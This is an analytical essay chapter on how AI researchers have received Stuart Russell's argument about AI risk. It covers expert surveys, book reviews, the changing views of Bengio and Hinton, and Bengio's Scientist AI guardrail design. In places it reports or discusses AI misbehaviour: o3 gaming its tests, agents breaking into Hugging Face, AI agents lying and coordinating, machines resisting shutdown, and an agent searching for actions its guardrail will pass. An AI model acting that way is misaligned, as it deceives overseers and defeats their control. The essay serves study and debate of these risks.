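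Ng's claim that the problem is distant also hides a lot of uncertainty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10% chance that this would happen within nine years, by 2025. If a safe design takes fifteen years to develop, then by this forecast people who started in 2016 had a more than one in ten chance of finishing too late.

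### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with data. He complained that Bostrom relied mainly on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and he suspected that Bostrom had asked the wrong experts. Müller and Bostrom reported the most important of these surveys, from 2012 and 2013, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence within another thirty years. Etzioni's suspicion was reasonable, because about 31% of all the people invited replied, but 64% of those who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence did, and they were likely to be enthusiasts.

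In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, sent one question to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. The question, which followed Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016 under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

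Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was annoyed that Etzioni counted his answer as a lack of concern. He wrote a reply with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and one of Grace's co-authors. Their article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Etzioni had asked the Fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they considered it a threat. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that anyone who expected superintelligence later than that was unworried, which would include Russell and Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable, and that his reasoning would also justify ignoring climate change.

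They added that Bostrom's survey did ask about harm. More than half of those who replied from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. This is weaker evidence of concern about extinction than it seems, because "on balance bad" could just as easily mean mass unemployment.

Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that on the remaining differences "time will tell". His poll shows that most senior researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Russell agreed, and disputed only whether 25 years was long enough to stop worrying.

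Some researchers seemed to go further and deny that superhuman AI was possible. Etzioni and Rodney Brooks co-wrote a 2016 report for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence that dismissed "superhuman robots on the horizon" and said they were probably not even possible. Russell compares this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He blames tribalism, in which researchers defend AI against perceived attacks. But the sentence in the report is about a race of robots like those in films, so he may have read too much into it.

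Etzioni also accused people who warned about AI of neglecting its benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents, and Mark Zuckerberg made a similar complaint. Russell answers that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity, and that the benefits disappear if the risks aren't dealt with. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before the Chernobyl accident. An opponent could use the same history to argue that fear can also do damage, since Germany closed its last reactors while it was still burning coal.

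### How the forecasts have aged

Most researchers who read the 2019 Facebook debate expected to have plenty of time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang, Michael Horowitz and colleagues, reports a survey from late 2019 in which AI researchers collectively gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) reports the results. In 2016, respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2061. In 2022 that date was 2060, and fourteen months later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, it was 2047. Anyone who had used the 2022 forecast to decide when to start work would then have had 24 years left rather than 37, and a long forecast is a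 poor reason to wait if it can shrink that quickly.

Some forecasts for particular skills were too early and others too late. In 2016 respondents expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and about 43 years to routinely produce theorems for top journals. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. Respondents in 2023 still thought that was in the future, and expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. By 2026 AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and were solving open problems in mathematics.

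In 2016, respondents also expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers within 10 to 13 years, but AI researchers only after 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

Nobody has yet built a machine that is better than people at every task, so the 80 Fellows who said superintelligence would not arrive by 2026 were right. But Ng's comparison is much weaker now, because researchers can study misbehaviour in existing systems, such as o3 gaming its tests and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. This behaviour also gives some support to LeCun's prediction that faults would show up in weaker systems first.

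A researcher's forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is a poor guide to whether they worry about it. LeCun thinks human-level AI could arrive within a decade and is not alarmed, while Russell was already alarmed in 2016, when he expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away. They disagree about how hard such a system will be to control.

### A few bright people

Kanta Dihal, who led a project on stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, reviewed *Human Compatible* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Physics Today, February 2020). Her objection doesn't depend on forecasts. She praises the book's clarity and its jokes, and sympathises with Russell over how the press treated him. Less than two hours after he told a closed meeting of the World Economic Forum that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime, the Daily Telegraph was quoting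 him beside pictures of rampaging Terminators.

She complains that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about pressing problems such as algorithmic injustice. She thinks Russell should have asked whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when people are causing enough trouble with the AI they already have. She considers superintelligence a much smaller risk to Russell's children than global warming or a world war, but gives no estimate of any of these risks. She also misreads Russell's statement that machines are beneficial if they can be expected to achieve people's objectives. She calls it his definition of intelligence, but he proposes it as a replacement for the goal of building intelligent machines.

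Russell ends one chapter by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem. Dihal agrees, but she emphasizes "a few". They would have almost nothing to argue about if Russell wanted only that, but he ends the IEEE Spectrum extract by calling for researchers to rebuild the foundations of AI. Someone who thinks the problem deserves only a small research group has good reason to resist that.

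Research on Russell's problem competes with research on present harms more in some cases than in others. Work to stop a social media feed from maximising anger serves both causes, since the feed is one of Russell's main examples and already harms people. Proving theorems about off switches doesn't address a present harm, and a university that hires someone to do it may have one fewer post for a researcher studying biased hiring software.

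AI researchers seem to share some of Dihal's priorities. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86%, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set right ranked seventh by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern", just behind bias that makes unjust situations worse.

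### What researchers think of Russell's argument

The AI Impacts surveys are the most direct evidence of how ordinary AI researchers responded to Russell's diagnosis. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the organisers showed some respondents the same passage from his 2014 essay. The passage summarises his argument about incomplete objectives and machines that protect themselves, and ends by comparing the problem to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

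Respondents then said whether the argument pointed to an important problem. They also compared the problem with others in AI, saying how valuable it was to work on today and how hard it was. The 2016 figures come from Grace and colleagues' first paper, and the 2022 figures from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In 2023 about 1,300 people answered each question.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
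|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| Moderately important | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| Harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

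A large part of the field shared Ng's view in 2016. In a survey of AI experts that year, seven in ten respondents thought that Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem, yet 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. AI Impacts presented these results positively in its summary, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), reporting "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments and noting that a third of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others. The summary is accurate but emphasizes the minority view.

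By 2023 the answers about value had become almost symmetrical, with 31% choosing "more valuable" or "much more valuable" and 30% choosing "less" or "much less". Most respondents did not rate the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, but 70% rated it at least as valuable, which is fairly high in a field that includes medical imaging and machine translation.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how many researchers think the problem is real but not urgent, if "real" means at least moderately important and "not urgent" means less valuable to work on now than other problems. In 2016, 70% of respondents rated the problem as real in this sense and 63% as not urgent, so between 33% and 63% held both views. The same calculation gives 16% to 30% for 2023. A majority may therefore have held this view in 2016, but only a minority did by 2023.

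A researcher can consistently believe that the problem is real but not urgent. The value of working on a problem depends on its importance, on whether anyone can make progress, and on how many others are already working on it. A researcher who thinks the problem is both very important and very hard might reasonably leave it until somebody finds a better approach.

The answers show less clearly which part of Russell's argument people accepted, because the passage combines his modest claim, that people will write bad objectives, with his bolder one, that capable machines will protect themselves. LeCun, who thinks guardrails are an essential part of any design, could have ticked "very important" without accepting Russell's claim about the coffee robot. Answers to another 2023 question suggest where the doubts lie. Respondents judged how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems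 in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and the only trait with a median answer below an even chance was taking actions to attain power. The passage also omits Russell's remedy, so the surveys don't show what researchers think about machines that are uncertain of human preferences.

Many respondents accepted the argument but were unimpressed by public alarm. In 2023, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 74 people who described such misunderstandings in 2016, 18% said the public underestimates how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress, which was the most common answer.

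### Who answered, and how the questions shaped the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts had working addresses for 18,459 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016. Such rates are normal for large surveys of experts, but the results could still be misleading if the people who replied differ from those who didn't.

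To limit and check for response bias, the organisers described the topic only as the future of AI progress, offered each participant $50, and compared a sample of respondents with a sample of people who hadn't replied. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in industry were also underrepresented, but neither group's forecasts differed significantly from other respondents'. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would surpass people, which suggests that enthusiasts didn't dominate the results. Researchers who find the whole subject silly may still have ignored the invitation.

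At least one well-known sceptic, former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, did leave for that kind of reason. He read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The survey was opened by 492 people who answered nothing. If all of them would have dismissed Russell's argument, the share who called it at least very important would fall from 54% to about 46%, which is still far more support than Etzioni's headline suggested.

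Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell), objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, which fits the lower response rate among highly cited researchers. Other critics pointed out that some of the survey's funding came from backers of effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction.

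Van Erven's criticism and Dietterich's point about assumptions apply mainly to the extinction questions, which produced most of the headlines. The questions about Russell's argument described a mechanism and did not ask anyone to guess a probability. Their weaknesses were that three of the five answers about importance began with "Yes", and that the organisers named Russell as the source, which might have swayed people who learned AI from his textbook.

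Wording can greatly change survey answers in this field. In 2023, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at all *tasks* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over all *occupations* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their forecasting questions to detect such effects, but they report only one version of the Russell questions, so the 54% could be quite different with other phrasing. The trend since 2016 is more reliable because the phrasing stayed the same.

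The share of respondents who put Russell's problem among the most important in the field rose from 5% in 2016 to 21% in 2022, then fell to 13% in 2023. In a discussion of the 2022 results, Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey, noticed that the questionnaire displayed the logo of MIRI, an institute known for its warnings about superintelligence, and asked whether this had affected who took part. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, replied that the organisers had no data on this and that he could think of no good way to find out. If the logo put sceptics off, the 2022 figure was too high and opinion may have risen more steadily than the table shows.

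Other surveys found less concern, though none asked about Russell's argument. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in that group took part. The median respondent in the 2019 survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance, compared with 5% in each of the AI Impacts surveys.

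### Does reading Russell change anyone's mind?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the reasons for these opinions. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work.

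Among Field's respondents, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was "too far away to be worth worrying about", but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that AI could cause well before it reaches general intelligence, which Field defined as outdoing the best human scientists.

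The respondents also read one of four short texts, which Field assigned at random: an excerpt from Russell's 2014 essay, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a baseline WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. They rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. People found Russell's text the most convincing, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant, and no text shifted opinions significantly. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and Russell's text may have persuaded a fair number of readers or none.

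Field also asked how well the experts knew certain terms. He writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the body of the paper, 21% knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more, because the 63% includes people who had only heard of it.

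Even with the correct figure, most of these experts knew little about instrumental convergence, the concept at the centre of Russell's diagnosis. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others had overstated catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Plenty of sceptics also know the idea. LeCun, for example, said in 2019 that he understood instrumental convergence, but he rejected the conclusion.

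In interviews summarised online under the title *analyze transcripts*, AI researchers were split over whether an advanced system would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Those who doubted it mostly said that designers wouldn't give the system an objective that created the problem, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it. LeCun had made both arguments to Russell on Facebook.

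## From partial agreement to alarm: Bengio, Hinton and the book's supporters

The best-known researcher to say that Russell's *Human Compatible* changed his mind is Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning with probabilities. In an endorsement at the front of the Penguin paperback, Pearl calls himself "a convert to Russell's concerns" about people's ability to control superintelligent machines. He adds that Russell, unlike "outside alarmists and futurists", is a leading authority on AI.

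Neither Pearl's endorsement nor Yoshua Bengio's mentions the remedy. Bengio praises the book for tackling machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend", which is the modest half of Russell's diagnosis. The writer Brian Christian went further, saying that nobody had shown a clearer way forward, and on the American edition the psychologist Daniel Kahneman praised the book for offering a new solution as well as a warning. Publishers print only praise, so these endorsements can't show how researchers in general received the book, but they do show what each person was willing to say publicly.

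Newspaper critics mostly liked the book too. Ian Sample, the Guardian's science editor, chose it as one of his books of the year and wrote that it tackles what Russell "believes to be" a fundamental flaw in AI. Richard Waters praised its intellectual rigour in the Financial Times, and Matthew Hutson enjoyed its dry wit in the Wall Street Journal. The lines Penguin quotes from them are more about the writing than the argument. John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, gave Russell's remedy more attention. In his Times Higher Education review, titled *Human Compatible*, Gilbey (2019) calls Russell's position a well-argued middle ground and his three principles a potential strategy, though "far from a road map".

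Scott Alexander, who already agreed with Russell, wrote the most detailed favourable review, published on Slate Star Codex in January 2020. He accepts Russell's diagnosis almost entirely. He thinks Russell needs much weaker assumptions than Bostrom did, since Russell only has to show that machines will eventually become cleverer than people and that this might be a problem.

Alexander also welcomes Russell's remedy and explains one of its advantages well. Suppose a robot is rewarded for hearing its owner say "thank you". A weak robot has to take out the rubbish to hear it, but a strong one could get more thanks, faster, by holding the owner at gunpoint. Russell's robot would treat the words as evidence that it had pleased its owner, and thanks given at gunpoint wouldn't be evidence of that.

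Alexander's doubts are about the robot's starting beliefs. In an example from the book, a robot concludes that a person values paper clips at 80 cents, when she values them at 80 cents only on weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered the day of the week can't discover this. But one that considers every possible distinction will learn only what she wanted at a particular time and place, such as 12:08 one morning in her bedroom. Russell admits that nobody has a working system that solves this, but says the general idea fits within current thinking about machine learning. Alexander found this answer "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

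He was also unimpressed by the chapter on present misuses of AI, which he thought exaggerated the harm from faked videos and biased algorithms. Dihal, by contrast, complained that Russell spent too little time on today's problems. Alexander suspected that Russell included the chapter to make the rest of the book sound normal to readers who already worried about social media.

### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

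In 2019 Bengio agreed with much of Russell's argument but was not alarmed by it. In October 2026 he wrote about those years in an open letter to researchers he had taught or influenced, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He says he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that somebody else would deal with them in time.

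ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, ended that. Bengio writes that he realised the field was much closer than he had assumed to building powerful systems that nobody knew how to control. He could not bear to leave the future of his children and grandchildren to chance, and decided to devote his career to reducing the risks.

At about the same time, Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about how soon superintelligent machines might arrive. He had been pessimistic about controlling them for years. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he expected such machines "no sooner than 2070". In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely, and told the New York Times he no longer thought they were "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

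Hinton's reasons were technical. He told MIT Technology Review that a large language model had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that the machines might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. Digital systems can also run as many identical copies that each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned. People can share knowledge only slowly, by talking.

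Bengio and Hinton both revised their estimates of how soon the problem would arrive, but neither said he had found a flaw in his old reply to Russell's argument about objectives. Their change of mind is therefore strong evidence against the view that the problem is real but too distant to worry about, and weaker evidence about whether capable machines would resist correction. LeCun saw the same chatbots and wasn't alarmed, because he thinks systems of that kind can't become much smarter than they are.

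Bengio's confession is awkward because researchers who can talk themselves out of a worry because they love their work might also talk themselves into one, and the letter was meant to persuade people to quit their jobs. But the timing he gives fits what he wrote in 2019 and 2023, so there is no reason to doubt the outline of his story.

### The argument after ChatGPT

In May 2023 Bengio set out his reasons in the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so engineers could in principle build something as intelligent. He argues that a computer with human learning abilities would surpass people, because it can copy itself, share experience between copies and read far more. He adds that researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. A system that combined these abilities with goals that didn't strictly include human well-being would be "potentially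 rogue", meaning it could do catastrophic harm.

Bengio defines a rogue AI by the harm it could do, and he concedes that the harm may not happen. But he argues that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, and that a slight misalignment matters more as the gap in power between AI and people widens. Like Russell, he imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change and the AI designing a virus to kill most of them.

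Unlike Russell, he puts deliberate misuse first. In his simplest route to disaster, someone who wants to kill large numbers of people follows a publicly available recipe for a rogue AI. He discusses accidents caused by an AI's subgoals later in the essay, as a broader but "less well understood" danger. He had also raised deliberate misuse in 2019, and Russell's remedy does not address it.

In the essay, Bengio also replies to LeCun, who had said in 2019 that laws correct the objectives of companies. Bengio agrees that society tells companies to maximise profit while obeying the law, as a stand-in for providing useful things without doing harm. But companies find loopholes, and by lobbying to change the laws they alter their own objective. He compares this to wireheading, a term from experiments in which an animal with an electrode in its brain presses a lever for pleasure until it starves.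 A machine that gained control of its own reward might similarly pursue little except keeping that control.

Hinton put the argument about subgoals more simply. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that more energy helps with almost anything, so robots might reroute all the electricity to their own chips. Another useful subgoal, he said, would be making more copies of themselves. He repeated the warning that October on 60 Minutes, and CBS News' *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* reports his view that no path guarantees safety. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* reports that he also told the programme he had no regrets about his research, because of the good it could do.

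By 2026 Hinton had a more careful version, which bears on Melanie Mitchell's objection about common sense. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an interview in which Hinton imagines an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI would decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world, and that they probably didn't want it to kill them.

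Hinton therefore agrees with Mitchell that a clever enough system would understand the request given to Russell's climate machine, but he doesn't think this is enough. Greater intelligence might make people safer if the machine's main concern were their well-being, but he said of present systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." He expects even a benevolent superintelligence to take control away from people much of the time, because that is the way to get things done. Like the robot behind Zador's forcefield, a machine could do this without misunderstanding anybody or wanting anyone dead.

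Bengio and LeCun, who are friends, kept arguing in public. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* describes an October 2023 Facebook debate that began when LeCun asked experts who didn't believe in the threat of extinction to speak up. Bengio had been calling for a group of countries to organise humanity's defence against dangerous AI.

Bengio's best reply to LeCun's safeguard terms came the following July, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He considers a machine given a goal, G, and a safety specification, S, which describes in ordinary language what it mustn't do. If the machine can easily reach G without violating any reasonable interpretation of S, everything goes well. Otherwise it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a strong search is likely to find an interpretation of S that fits its wording but defeats its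 purpose.

For example, a hospital might ask an AI to shorten its waiting list without harming patients. The rule causes no trouble as long as better scheduling shortens the list. Once scheduling can't shorten it any further, the easiest remaining option may be to change who counts as waiting. Bengio compares the problem to drafting a contract when the other side has better lawyers. He also doubts that people could keep patching the rules, as they do with tax law, because they might not get many attempts against a machine cleverer than they are.

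LeCun answers that hard-wired guardrails leave the machine nothing to interpret. In an interview for Time's *Yann LeCun*, he says that Hinton and Bengio can't imagine how to make such systems safe, but that he has thought about it for years. His approach may well work for a rule about knives near people. But Bengio's argument concerns rules that nobody can write as a formula, such as "don't harm patients", and LeCun's requirement that machines submit to humans has the same problem.

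In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Bengio addressed LeCun's old point that a trained system carries out its task without regard to its training objective. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he accepts that rewards only adjust the network during training. But he says the trained system still behaves as if rewards were coming, so the best way to predict it is to ask what a rational pursuer of those rewards would do. He uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for this, without making any claim about consciousness.

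The same essay gives two possible sources for behaviour that looks like self-preservation. One is the instrumental subgoal that Russell described. The other is imitation, because the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about survival and control. Zador and LeCun had argued that AI would have no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection, but a model that imitates humans might pick up some of the traits that natural selection gave them. If imitation is the main cause, the behaviour supports Russell's warning but doesn't confirm his explanation.

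Bengio is less careful in interviews. He told the World Economic Forum that "almost every entity wants to preserve itself", which is close to the mistake LeCun and Zador accused people of making in 2019. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Bengio warned of machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Someone who had seen the argument only in this form could reasonably think LeCun had already answered it.

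### What they signed with Russell

Bengio and Russell signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton did not, but in May all three signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton and Russell published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in Science with 22 co-authors, including Kahneman and Anca Dragan. They warn that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems that pursue undesirable goals. To reach those goals, the systems could gain people's trust, acquire resources and influence decision-makers. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and ask companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety and ethical use.

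This paper is good evidence that Hinton and Bengio had accepted Russell's diagnosis, including his bolder claim about losing control. It reveals little about their view of his remedy. It calls for research on problems such as overseeing systems more capable than their testers and understanding what happens inside them, but it doesn't single out uncertainty about preferences as the answer.

Bengio and Russell also joined Michael Cohen and two others on a shorter Science paper that April, "Regulating advanced artificial agents". It says that a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods to maximise a reward would have an incentive to stop people from interfering with that reward. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents. A researcher can hold that view without knowing how to build a safe alternative, but by then Bengio was working on one that differed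 from Russell's.

### Scientist AI

Bengio wrote in 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would understand the world but have no agency. He and his colleagues developed this idea into a design called Scientist AI in their February 2025 paper, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks". They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have as little as possible of the other two.

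Bengio's proposed Scientist AI has two components. One proposes theories that might explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It shouldn't accept a claim just because many people repeat it. A flat-earth website is evidence that somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, and the best theory explains why they wrote it.

Bengio wants to use such a predictor as a guardrail around an ordinary AI agent. The agent proposes an action, and the predictor estimates the chance that the action would do serious harm. If the estimate is above a limit set by people, the guardrail blocks the action. In "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (2024), Bengio and others discuss how to make that estimate when several theories fit the evidence.

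Suppose an agent running a town's water supply wants to add a new cleaning chemical, and its guardrail allows at most a 1% chance of harm. Under one theory, which has a 99.5% probability given the data so far, the chemical breaks down safely and has a 0.1% chance of poisoning anyone. Under a rival theory, which has a 0.5% probability, it reacts with old pipes and has a 60% chance of poisoning people. A predictor that used only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%, while averaging over both gives about 0.4%. Both estimates are under the limit, so the guardrail would let the agent go ahead.

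The cautious rule in the 2024 paper multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory, and relies on the theory with the largest product. Here the products are about 0.001 for the safe theory and 0.003 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's 60% chance of harm and blocks the chemical. If tests on old pipes keep coming back clean, the rival theory becomes less probable. Once its probability falls below about 0.17%, the safe theory has the larger product and the guardrail allows the chemical.

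Bengio and his co-authors prove that with enough data this rule won't underestimate the true chance of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and, in its simplest form, that the data are independent samples from an unchanging process. The world doesn't fully meet either condition, and a real system could only approximate the calculation with a neural network. The rule also blocks many harmless actions when there is little evidence.

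Russell and Bengio both want uncertainty to make a machine cautious, but Bengio's Scientist AI is uncertain about which theory of the world is true, rather than about what people want. It would probably let a household robot put away a half-finished jigsaw even if someone wanted it left out, because that causes no serious harm.

The gap narrows if the question about harm is asked in ordinary language. "Would this seriously harm anyone?" is ambiguous, and the predictor could hold several theories about what people mean by it, just as it does about water pipes. A guardrail that blocked any action that was harmful under any plausible reading of the word would be uncertain about human values in something like Russell's sense. But it would only try to find out what people want it to prevent, not what they would enjoy.

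Russell's robot has a reason to leave its off switch working, whereas Scientist AI is supposed to have no plans to interrupt. But when Scientist AI serves as a guardrail for another agent, that agent still has its goal and, if Russell is right, reasons to resist being switched off. The guardrail has to recognise every attempt to resist as harmful, and an agent that searches hard for actions the guardrail will pass resembles the generator in Bengio's own 2019 example, which learns to produce whatever a frozen judge will approve.

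### Can a useful system have no goals?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on a forum where many readers share Bengio's worries, raises several other difficulties. Its author says that reinforcement learning, the method Bengio most distrusts, is also how AI systems learn new models of cause and effect, and that Bengio's design relies on conditional probabilities, which capture only correlations. A predictor may also need to learn from human writing, and a system that has done so can play malicious characters.

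The complaint about cause and effect seems too strong, since a theory that the predictor weighs can itself be causal, such as "the chemical reacts with old pipes." The harder question is whether the machine can find good theories without running experiments, because choosing experiments in order to learn is already a way of pursuing a goal.

LeCun objected to the whole idea on Facebook in February 2026, saying that every useful system has an objective. Bengio replied that his objection is to hidden goals. That month LeCun also told a summit in New Delhi that human-level AI was still years away, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026).

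Taken literally, LeCun is right, because engineers would train Scientist AI to make its probabilities match the evidence, which is a fixed objective. But Bengio needs the training never to reward an answer for its effects. A forecaster paid for accuracy, for example, might cause a bank run by predicting one and then be paid for being right. To avoid this, the designers have to score predictions so that the system gains nothing by changing the world to fit them.

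LeCun and Bengio have more in common on hidden goals than either tends to admit. LeCun's planner has objectives that engineers can, in principle, inspect, and Bengio distrusts language models because the goals they acquire in training aren't written down anywhere. They disagree about what to do once the goals are visible. LeCun would let the machine act on them, with guardrails built into its objective, while Bengio wants a separate system with no stake in the outcome to check each action.

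Bengio has since conceded that he presented the idea badly. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he had talked too much about safe oracles when companies want and build agents. In the short term, he would use the predictor to improve the monitors that companies already run around agents they don't trust. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he described the non-agentic system as the starting point for building safe agents in the long run.

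### The autumn of 2026

LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build Scientist AI, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI works at the scale of the best commercial models.

On 23 September Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council about the summer's incidents. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, gave speeches that he later described as very similar to his own. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling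 for international AI regulator* that in October he and Hinton were among some 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public. He repeated his warnings in late November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

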